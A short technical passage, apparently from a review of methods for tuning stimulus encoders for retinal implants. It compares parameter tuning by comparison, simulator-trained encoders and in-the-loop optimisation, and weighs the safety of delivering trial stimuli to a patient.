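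Tuning by comparison adjusts only 13 numbers, so it needs the fewest evaluations but cannot correct errors that those numbers don't affect. A possible compromise is to train the encoder on a simulator and use the patient's time for a few local corrections, but none of these studies tested that on a patient.

When the true system is in the loop, it also receives the bad stimuli that the optimiser tries. On a display, a bad stimulus is only a poor image shown for a second, but an implant would deliver it to the retina as electric current. The mouse experiment kept every pulse within a fixed range of amplitudes, and an implant would have to apply its safety limits to every trial. A method that searches only a model exposes nobody to these trials, but its stimuli are then tested for the first time on the patient.
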